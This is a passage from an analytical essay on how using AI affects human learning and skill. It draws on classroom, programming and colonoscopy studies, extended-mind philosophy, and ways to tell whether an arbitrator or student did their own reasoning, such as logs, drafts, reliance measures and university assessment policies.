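The economic model in *Cognitive Debt* uses a similar measure of substitution, the fraction of cognitively demanding steps that a person outsources to AI. If steps 3, 4 and 5 are the demanding ones and AI does one of them, substitution is one third. AI that serves purely as a tutor, verifier or source of feedback counts as zero, provided that the person has to reason from first principles. That exception is sensible, but it makes the measure depend on whether the person still reasons as well as on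 who performed each step, and two students given the same explanation might differ in that.

### Answers and hints in a mathematics class

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, which compared two ways of helping them. The trial ran in autumn 2023, and *PNAS* published it in 2025. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem resembled one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards final grades.

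The researchers assigned about 50 classes to three groups. One practised with only a textbook and notes. Another also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. The third had a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Its instructions also contained correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
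| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each AI group's score is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the tool. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 percentage points. The hint-giving tutor more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did no better in the exam than students who used a textbook.

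A chatbot could harm learning by giving students wrong answers or by doing their work for them. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and when Bastani and colleagues sent it repeatedly, the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones it got wrong. The researchers found little sign of this and concluded that the main problem was students using the chatbot as a crutch.

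That conclusion fits the structural test, because the plain chatbot could do the whole problem and the tutor left the last part to the student. But the two tools also differed in accuracy, and no group in the trial used a chatbot that always gave the full, correct answer. Today's plain chatbots come much closer to doing that, since they rarely get school mathematics wrong. Each exam also came right after the practice, so the trial didn't measure what students remembered a month later.

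The students misjudged the effects. Those with the plain chatbot did worse in the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the hint-giving tutor thought they had done better than they would have without it, but they had not.

### Programmers learning a new library

Experienced workers face a similar choice when they have to learn a new tool. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

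Shen and Tamkin had to distinguish useful from useless effort while designing the experiment. In a pilot, several people without AI got stuck on Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio, and only 60% of the group without AI finished, compared with 90% of the group with it. They therefore gave everyone syntax hints in the main experiment. This was a reasonable decision about what the programmers were there to learn, and they made it before seeing the main results.

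The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower than those without, or about 15% of the possible points. The paper reports the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Those with AI were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

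Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
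| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three patterns averaged about 69%, close to the average for those who had no AI. The results of the seven who asked only about concepts support the structural test, because they did the coding themselves and learned from it. The results of the two at the bottom of the table do not support it, because AI wrote their code, just as it did for the people in the first row, and they differed from those people in the questions they asked afterwards. Their finished programs alone would have looked the same as those of people who learned very little.

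Two people are far too few to show that this method works. Participants also chose how to use the AI, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. The randomised comparison shows that access to AI reduced average learning in this setting, but not that persuading someone to use the AI differently would raise their score.

Other details from the recordings fit the idea that only some kinds of effort help people learn. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it. People without AI typically met three errors, while people with AI met one, and more of the errors in the group without AI came from misunderstanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think people learned what the quiz tested by resolving these errors. People probably learned nothing from fixing mistyped variable names.

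The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could. Nobody asked them to learn, so those who handed over the coding to save time didn't really fail to. A programmer who must maintain the code at work next month has a better reason to understand it. However, AI agents now need much less user involvement than a chat assistant did, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning further.

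Developers' own accounts are broadly similar. Most of those interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error, and that a person's own attitude was the main protection against this. But they also said that junior colleagues ask the AI about syntax and ask senior staff about business rules and system design. If that leaves more time for the harder questions, the juniors may be losing one skill while gaining practice at another.

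### When an AI tutor helps

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students in Berlin studied an economics text for 25 minutes and then took a test without the text or any AI. Some had only the text to study, while others could also question a GPT-4 tutor, either from the start or after reading alone for 10 minutes.

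Students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations above those with only the text. Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 above them, a gain that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected the delay to help, because students would first have to read for themselves. The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor became available. Those with free access asked little at first and more as they read on, which seems a natural way to use a tutor.

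This result conflicts less with the one from Turkey than it first appears to. The Berlin students had no exercises while they studied, so they couldn't get finished work from the AI, and they earned 25 cents for each correct answer on the test. In Turkey, students could raise their grades by copying answers during practice. Making students wait for the tutor also differs from making them commit to an answer first, since a student could spend those 10 minutes without attempting one.

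People can learn even from a complete solution. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who received worked solutions from ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with about 2% for those who had no help. A worked solution carries out every step that belongs to the skill, so it would count as the most harmful kind of help under the structural test. Learners can still learn from it if they study it and then have to solve another problem alone.

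The structure of a task therefore determines what a learner could hand over, but not whether the learner will do so or what happens next. In *AI at School*, Bastani says most students want to complete the assignment and so don't benefit, while very good students sometimes improve. The article also reports that only about 5% of students in studies of earlier learning tools, including Khan Academy's, used the tools as recommended. In Berlin, the gains went mainly to students who started with less knowledge of the subject and to those who said they were less prone to procrastinate.

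Teachers can change how students use a tutor. Fischer and colleagues cite a study by De Simone and others in which GPT-4 improved learning only when combined with a teacher's guidance, structured prompts and material that matched the curriculum. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring, likewise attributes its good results to a design that barred the AI from giving answers and emphasised strategy and reflection. Both studies combined a structural rule with human guidance, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

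A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between tasks in which students solved problems and tasks in which they acquired knowledge. This is only weak evidence that task structure doesn't matter, because a student who asks for a hint and one who asks for the answer would both be counted as solving problems.

Evidence from ordinary study suggests that being able to hand work over to AI affects how much students learn. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT was released, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily do, and they later did worse on supervised retention tests. Separating the effect of task structure from that of motivation would take a trial that varied both, for instance by testing two tutors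 that structure the task differently, each in classes where practice counts towards a grade and in classes where it doesn't.

### Doctors who sometimes work with AI

Experts have less to learn from each task, but they may lose skills that they stop using. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination, and the doctor decides what to do about them.

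Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

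If the AI caused the fall, this case fits the four-stage model of automation poorly. In the older experiments, losses were steepest when a machine began to select decisions, but this system only directed the doctor's attention. Under the skill-based test, however, noticing small growths would be a step worth protecting, because it is the skill in question.

But the AI may not have been the cause. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that workload or tiredness could explain the lower rate. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed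 their habits.

Another figure in the study supports that caution. When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, also below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. That difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Still, a general decline in detection during those months would help explain the lower rates both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that AI looks good in clinical trials partly because it makes the doctors in the comparison group worse.

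Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a published reply to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors with a reliable aid may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or assessing what they find. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails, for example through regular periods of work without it. This is plausible, but nobody measured where the Polish doctors focused their attention. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

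A later Norwegian trial tested what happens after AI is withdrawn by following 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 mm across.

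| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but the trial couldn't show that they kept the gain. Neither group became significantly worse afterwards. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. They were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

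Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If both results are right, doctors may look less carefully while they are used to having AI and recover once it is gone. That would be a change in attention rather than a lasting loss of skill, but hospitals would still need to know about it because AI systems fail on ordinary working days.

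The evidence in medicine is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and even found that those who had trained with AI later performed better, though the sample is too small to be conclusive.

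### Essays, recall and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the study that did most to popularise the term "cognitive debt", offers weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The researchers divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brains' electrical activity over three sessions. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

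The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Some of these differences persisted when they wrote without ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that prolonged use may impair engagement and learning.

*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but 54 participants would be low by most standards for so many comparisons. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without explaining clearly how they chose the tests or corrected for their number. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* also contradicts itself about which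 group quoted more accurately in the last session.

The connectivity results are hard to interpret even if they are sound. Less connectivity could mean less thought, but it could also mean a different strategy or lower motivation, as Stanković and colleagues note. People who had ChatGPT write sentences for them had written less of the essay, so it isn't surprising that they felt less ownership of it and remembered fewer of its sentences. Remembering a sentence is also a poor test of whether someone understands the argument.

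Stanković and colleagues' most useful observation is that people in the search-engine group quoted from their essays about as well as people with no tools. They take this as evidence against the claim that handing more over to a tool always creates more cognitive debt. But we would expect this result if the relevant effort lies in composing the text. A search engine supplies material that the writer must still turn into sentences, while ChatGPT can supply the sentences. The study was too small to confirm that explanation, and it didn't measure whether anyone became a worse writer.

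### Whether a reliable tool is part of the mind

All these experiments take the AI away and treat what the person can do without it as their real ability. Some philosophers would object to that. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people going to a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes everything down in a notebook he always carries, and he looks the address up there. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. In their view, if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, it can also be part of a person's thinking when it happens outside.

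Applied to AI, the argument implies that reasoning done with a reliable tool can still be one's own, so testing programmers without their assistant would be a little like testing Otto without his notebook. Risko and Gilbert cite Clark and Chalmers, and a University of Cambridge summary of *Cognitive Offloading* describes offloading as a tangible case of the larger phenomenon.

Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that similar fears greeted the invention of writing. One of his examples is the board game Go. After AI programs began to beat the best human players, people's own moves became more original, and they weren't merely copying the machines. Clark wants people to learn to judge when a tool deserves their trust, which is itself a skill they could fail to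 develop.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have long replied that Clark confuses using a tool with the tool being part of the person's mind. A pencil does no mathematics, even if a mathematician needs it to finish a proof. This reply is weaker for AI than for pencils and notebooks, because AI can carry out the inference. But if the AI carries out the inference, that is also a reason to say that something other than the person did the reasoning.

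A chatbot also differs from Otto's notebook in ways that Clark and Chalmers considered important. Otto always has the notebook with him, finds things in it easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the entries and accepted each one as true at the time, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this earlier acceptance was necessary. They thought the internet would usually fail such conditions. An arbitrator who asks an AI which refusal started the 90 days gets an answer they have never considered. An AI that retrieves the arbitrator's own notes on earlier cases would be much more like the notebook.

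Automatic trust is also risky, because the more smoothly a tool fits into someone's thinking, the less likely that person may be to catch its mistakes. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* describes experiments in which researchers secretly changed information that people had stored outside their heads. People rarely noticed, and when the researchers inserted something new, people often came to remember it as though it had been there all along.

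Even someone who accepts the extended mind thesis could still want the experiments. A school may decide that its students will always have AI and stop caring whether they can factorise an expression alone, as many people stopped caring about long division. It would still have to ask which abilities students need to use the AI well. One is probably finding errors, the skill on which programmers with AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind those without it. Parties choosing an arbitrator may be content with one who thinks with AI, but they would have to agree to that, and one side's lawyers may be using the same model.

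The argument helps least when the person's job is to check the AI. If a supervisor's mind includes the AI being supervised, then an error in the AI is also an error in the supervisor's thinking, and the supervisor may well miss it again when rechecking with the same AI.

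## What outputs, logs and follow-up tests can show

Anyone who wants to know whether a person reasoned with AI or left the reasoning to it usually has to start from the finished work. According to Duke Kunshan University, a core assumption of many assessments is that the final product reflects the student's own understanding. Duckett (2026) writes in *When GenAI makes answers cheap, assessment must value judgement* that universities have often treated the final answer as evidence of the thinking behind it. Parties to an arbitration make much the same assumption when they read a signed award.

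### Two identical awards

Suppose two arbitrators decide the 90-day deadline case and their awards match word for word. One worked out which refusal started the clock and whether the clause was valid, wrote down the reasons and had AI improve the prose. The other asked an AI to decide and signed the result. Any test that examines only the text, however advanced, gets the same input both times, so it must give the same answer for both arbitrators and be wrong about one of them. This problem arises whenever both ways of working can produce the same text, which is easy to imagine in a case with two outcomes and a small set of reasons for each.

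Software that detects AI-written prose could at best establish who wrote the words, and the Hague court in the Yukos case had already explained why that doesn't settle who made the decision. A detail in the award that only someone at the hearing could know wouldn't settle it either, because the arbitrator could have typed that detail into the prompt.

A text can still be evidence if the two ways of working leave different traces on average. Take some invented numbers. Of 200 arbitrators, 100 let AI do the legal reasoning, and 10 of their awards cite a case that doesn't exist. The other 100 do their own reasoning, but one of them has AI add authorities at the end and also cites an invented case. The chance that AI did the reasoning is then:

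- *10 ÷ 11 ≈ 91%* for an award with an invented case
- *90 ÷ 189 ≈ 48%* for an award without one

Before reading any award, we would have put the chance that the arbitrator delegated the reasoning to AI at 50%. An invented case is strong evidence of careless AI use and some evidence of delegation. We learn almost nothing from an award without invented cases. If AI systems invent fewer cases in future, fewer awards will contain this evidence, however many arbitrators delegate.

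A Quebec judgment annulled an arbitration award that cited five fictitious authorities. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, then asked how anyone would "even be able to tell" if an arbitrator had relied too much on AI without making such glaring mistakes. Anyone trying to tell would need evidence from outside the award.

### Evidence from outside the text

| Evidence | What it can establish | How someone could fake or avoid it |
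|---|---|---|
| Log of the conversation with the AI | What the person asked, what the AI answered and in what order | Use another AI or account; stage a conversation afterwards |
| Time-stamped human draft | That a text existed before the AI gave its answer | Copy the draft from a different AI |
| Disclosure | What the person is willing to report | Leave things out |
| Oral questioning | Whether the person understands the work now | Study the AI's reasons beforehand; get hidden help during the questioning |
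| Repeating the task without AI | Whether the person can do such a task unaided | Memorise the AI's answer; use AI secretly |

A log is the most direct of these kinds of evidence. If it shows the arbitrator asking which refusal started the 90 days and pasting the reply into the award, the parties have good reason to complain. Logs are more convincing when they count against the person who produced them, because few people would fake evidence of their own misconduct. A log in which the arbitrator only asks for counterarguments is weaker evidence, since the arbitrator could have got the answer from another system first. If the employer or the AI company keeps the log, the user can't edit it, but it would still miss a second chatbot on the user's phone.

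Drafts can fill part of that gap. The simplest draft is the recorded first answer that prior commitment requires. Somebody other than the author should record the time, because anyone can reset the clock on their own computer. A series of drafts is harder to fake than a single one. In a series of notes, an arbitrator might favour November, then mention a sentence in the August letter, then change sides. But an AI could write a plausible series too, so drafts mainly make cheating harder.

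Disclosure takes little effort, but it is reliable only if people know how much they relied on the AI and report it honestly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.43, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. An honest arbitrator could report having used the AI "for background" after following its recommendations on every important issue.

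Oral questioning is an old method. An article on Wonkhe, a British higher education site, describes tutorials in which students used to read their essays aloud and then answer questions about them, with the questioning as the real exercise. A student who had copied the essay would have struggled, though one who had then studied it for several days might have done well. That may not bother a teacher who wanted the student to learn the material.

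The questioning has to happen in person. Case studies that the University of Sydney (2025) has shown its staff include AI assisting someone during an online oral exam.

Repeating the task works best with a new problem of the same kind, because repeating the original partly tests memory. An examiner might give the arbitrator a different file with an ambiguous first refusal. As in the experiments on skill, the result shows what the person can do without AI. Failure would cast doubt on a claim to have done the first file alone. Success is less informative, because capable people also delegate. Most arbitrators could presumably decide a deadline case unaided, so this test would rarely identify those who had delegated the first one.

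### Measuring how people respond to advice

Researchers can learn more than an examiner can because they control the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a measure for which a person answers a question, sees advice that is sometimes wrong, and answers again. They calculate two shares:

- **Right advice adopted:** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues call this relative AI reliance.
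- **Wrong advice resisted:** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer. They call this relative self-reliance.

Suppose a trainee arbitrator decides whether the notice came in time in 40 practice files with known answers:

| Trainee's first answer | AI's advice | Files | What the trainee does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 20 | Keeps the answer |
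| Wrong | Right | 10 | Switches in 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Keeps the answer in 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Keeps the answer |

The trainee adopted right advice in 6 of 10 cases (60%) and resisted wrong advice in 6 of 8 (75%). The trainee's correct files rose from 28 of 40 (70%) to 32 (80%), while the AI alone was right on 30 (75%). Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate if the person with AI does better than either alone, so the trainee's reliance was appropriate by their definition.

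The 22 files in which the trainee and the AI agreed from the start count towards neither share, because nobody can tell whether the final answer came from the trainee's first answer or from the advice. By a simpler measure, the trainee followed right advice in 26 files out of 30, or 87%, but in 20 of those the trainee already had the answer.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. People who saw only the AI's verdict adopted 29.6% of the right advice and 28.1% of the wrong advice, so they switched almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% of wrong advice that people resisted as a sign that they could recognise it, but people seem to have been reluctant to switch whether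 the advice was right or wrong.

A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They adopted 38.9% of the correct advice and 30.6% of the incorrect advice, which suggests they were slightly better at telling the two apart. The increase in correct advice adopted was barely statistically significant, and neither group was significantly more accurate after seeing the advice than before.

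A score from one task may be a poor guide to performance on another. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice only 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Different tasks, participants or ways of counting could explain the gap from the hotel-review results. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds only limited research on whether such measures are valid across fields.

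Even a good score describes a person's habits, so it can't show who did the reasoning in one past case. If the trainee later signs an award that matches an AI's recommendation, the 75% doesn't show whether they thought for themselves that time. They might also have reached the same answer without the AI, and the measure excludes such cases.

The method also makes people answer first, so it may make them look more independent than they are at work, where they can open the AI's answer straight away. It also needs questions with known answers. An arbitration body could test its members on when a time limit expired, but it would struggle to find clearly wrong advice on whether the notice clause is valid, because informed lawyers disagree about that.

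### Sorting conversations by the million

AI companies hold far more logs than people could read, and some have had AI sort them. Anthropic's Economic Index is the longest-running public attempt. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from both its consumer site and its API, the interface through which other software uses Claude. The sample covered one week in February. Claude labels the conversations, and the researchers see only grouped results, which protects users' privacy.

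Each conversation gets one of five labels, which fall into two groups:

| Label | Group | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth, such as translating a document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Asks for changes to the result, such as a more casual email |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works on a task with Claude over several rounds |
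| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on their own work |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for an explanation |

The figures for the consumer site come from the January 2026 edition, by Anthropic (2026). Its August values follow from the changes it reports.

| Month of the sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
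| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Augmentation then rose slightly to 53% in February 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land. People who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to work in several rounds and less likely to hand over whole tasks.

Automation can include assistive use, just as augmentation included substitutive use in the earlier example of the rewritten ruling. If an arbitrator tells Claude to put the letters in date order, the interaction is directive and counts as automation, but the arbitrator still does all the reasoning.

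The shares can also change without any change in how people think. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have caused some of the move back towards augmentation in November. What counts as one task also varies. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, splits a job into smaller requests, which the index labels as separate tasks, and none of these shows who planned the whole job.

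In the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, but doesn't update the overall split. The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. When the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

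In a separate study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude's consumer site for signs of people handing over judgement. They assessed three risks: that the AI would distort someone's beliefs about reality, that someone would leave moral judgements to it, and that someone would let it make or script decisions that depend on their values. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated each risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

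Severe cases of each kind made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software development. In some severe cases, users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and came back for the next message. In others, they asked whether they were in the wrong and accepted the AI's answer. Users rarely challenged the AI's moral judgements.

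The raters' accuracy is hard to assess. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The filter also missed roughly one in ten conversations with a moderate or severe rating. Sharma and colleagues describe the results as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

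The scale would also miss much of what matters in arbitration. Someone who occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on a moral question gets a mild rating, and only someone who does so systematically gets a severe one. An arbitrator who let the AI decide only whether the clause was valid would have asked a single legal question, which might not register. The scale's design is reasonable for a study of whether people act against their own values. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not in itself a problem and that losing a skill need not be one.

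### Thinking that leaves no transcript

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.018% of conversations, they found evidence that someone had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it, with comments like "it wasn't me". They found no such evidence for moral judgements, but they warn that this doesn't mean there was no harm. A person may never notice the harm, or may notice it and not return to tell the chatbot.

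User satisfaction doesn't supply the missing evidence. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings fell below average only where a conversation contained evidence, often a statement of regret, that the user had already made a moral judgement or acted in a way that conflicted with their values.

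The identical-output argument applies to transcripts as well as awards. One arbitrator spends two days on the file, writes "27 August" in a paper notebook and then checks it by asking Claude which refusal started the 90 days. Another asks the same question before reading anything. If both get the same answer and close the window, their logs are the same. The logs don't record what each arbitrator did before the conversation or does afterwards, when one might spend the weekend testing the answer against the letters while the other copies it into the award.

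Agents make this harder because much of the human contribution may happen before the only prompt. A programmer might spend a day designing software, then give the agent a ten-page plan and no further instructions. A researcher who counted only the rounds of interaction would see complete delegation. Reading the plan could reveal careful thought, but the programmer could have had another AI write it.

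A transcript can also mix several kinds of use. According to an article on a Times Higher Education site, a student may use AI as a tutor, a thinking partner, a structural aid and a means of production within one assignment. A single label for the whole conversation would hide the steps where the student stopped reasoning.

To look beyond transcripts, the June edition of the index linked the usage of about 9,700 people to a survey. Respondents who used Claude in more automated ways were about as likely as others to say they learned more with AI. Anthropic acknowledges that these self-assessments don't rule out a loss of skill. Such assessments can be wrong, as when students in the Turkish trial misjudged what they had learned.

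### Traffic lights for coursework

Universities have had to apply such evidence to far more people than arbitration bodies have. Many adopted traffic-light rules, which typically mark an assignment red if students may not use AI, orange if they may use it for some purposes and green if they may use it freely. In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) argue that such rules can't protect an assessment's validity, meaning its ability to show what a student can do.

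Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of change. A discursive change alters only the instructions, so it works only if students understand and choose to follow them. A structural change alters the task itself, so it works whether or not students comply. In an article republished by Stuff (2025), they give an example of each. Telling students that they may use AI only to edit a take-home essay is discursive. Replacing the essay with a series of writing tasks in class, so that a teacher can watch the work develop, is structural.

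Carrigan (2026) classes traffic-light systems, scales with four or five levels of permitted AI use, and signed declarations as discursive. Corbin and colleagues, quoted on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), conclude that such rules "direct behaviour they cannot monitor".

The argument seems right about take-home work. An orange rule that lets AI suggest a structure but not write sentences separates two steps that both happen on the student's own computer. If the student breaks the rule, the essay may look no different. Stefer and Fricke's lists for arbitrators are discursive in the same sense. A platform that withheld the AI's analysis until the arbitrator had recorded an answer would be a structural change.

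### Secure and open assessment at Sydney

The University of Sydney (2024) announced a policy that follows this logic by dividing assessments into two lanes from the second semester of 2025. Universitas 21 (2025), a network of universities, said about 25,000 assessments would be reclassified.

Under the University of Sydney's *Sydney Assessment Framework*, secure assessments, which include exams, tests, practical tasks and placements, take place in person under supervision. Examiners may ban, restrict or allow AI in them. All other assessments are open, and teachers may not ban or restrict AI in them because nobody could enforce such limits.

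Supervisors of secure assessments have to watch for smart glasses, rings and earpieces as well as phones, and the university concedes that securing every assessment would be too expensive and intrusive. In 2024, students sat exams and tests about 290,000 times and made more than 2.2 million submissions of all kinds. Sydney therefore plans secure assessments for important points in a degree and leaves most other work open.

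Open and secure tasks can also work as a pair. A student might prepare a presentation with AI as the open task, then answer live questions about it as the secure one. The questions test what the student knows, whoever made the slides. Students who expect such questions may have a reason to use AI differently.

Sydney no longer tries to establish who did the reasoning in each essay, which is the question that traffic lights raise. Its policy is instead to test whether students can reason under supervision. That suits a university, which needs to certify ability. It would do little for the parties to an arbitration, because a supervised exam could show that their arbitrator can decide deadline cases but not that the arbitrator decided theirs. The nearest equivalent would be for the arbitrator to state an answer to steps 4 and 5, with reasons, before leaving the hearing room, but many arbitrators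 would reasonably object that they need time to think.

Sydney still has some discursive rules. According to Universitas 21, its students may use AI in open assessments if they disclose it, and the university relies on them to do so honestly.

### What an unenforceable rule can still do

In *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, Carrigan accepts much of the case for redesigning assessments but thinks Corbin and colleagues are too dismissive of rules. Students often don't know what their teachers expect, and they can learn this from a clear rule. A rule also gives students and staff a reason to talk about AI, and shared standards can develop from those conversations. Once a university has said what it allows, it can deal with misconduct more precisely than under a general ban on cheating.

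These are good reasons to have rules, even if some violations go undetected. A student who wants to learn may not realise that asking AI for an essay plan skips the part of the work the exercise was meant to practise. Stating this in an orange rule can change what that student does. A rule also matters when evidence does turn up, such as an essay submitted with the AI's reply still attached, because the university can then point to what the student agreed to.

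Corbin and colleagues object that time spent writing such rules is not spent redesigning assessments. This is fair if a department stops once it has chosen its colours, but a short instruction takes little time to write and is useful while the redesign is under way. More seriously, an unenforceable rule can penalise the people who obey it. If two students compete for the same scholarship and only one follows the red rule, that student does more work and may get the lower mark. The rule is therefore least useful where the university most needs to know who did the reasoning, and most useful in work such as practice exercises, where marks matter little.

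Arbitrators have more to lose than students if they break a rule, because their future appointments depend on their reputation. Many would probably follow a clear rule against asking AI for a conclusion before reaching their own, even if nobody could check. The parties still couldn't tell which arbitrators had followed it.
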